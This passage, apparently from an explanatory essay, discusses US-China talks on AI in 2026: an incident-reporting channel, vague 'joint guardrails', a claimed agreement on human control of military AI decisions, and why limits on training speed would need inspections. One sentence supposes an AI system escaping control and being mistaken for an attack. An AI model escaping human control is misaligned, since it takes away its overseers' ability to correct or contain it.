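American law also can't slow China's developers directly, except by restricting the chips they use. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay under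 human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

A spoken promise about military decisions is close to the easiest kind of agreement on Amodei's list, a ban on a few dangerous uses. It doesn't limit how fast either country trains its models. The incident channel might be more useful at first, because it lets each government warn the other that an AI system has escaped control before the other mistakes it for an attack. But each government will learn only what the other chooses to report. A limit on training speed would require inspections that neither government has publicly offered.
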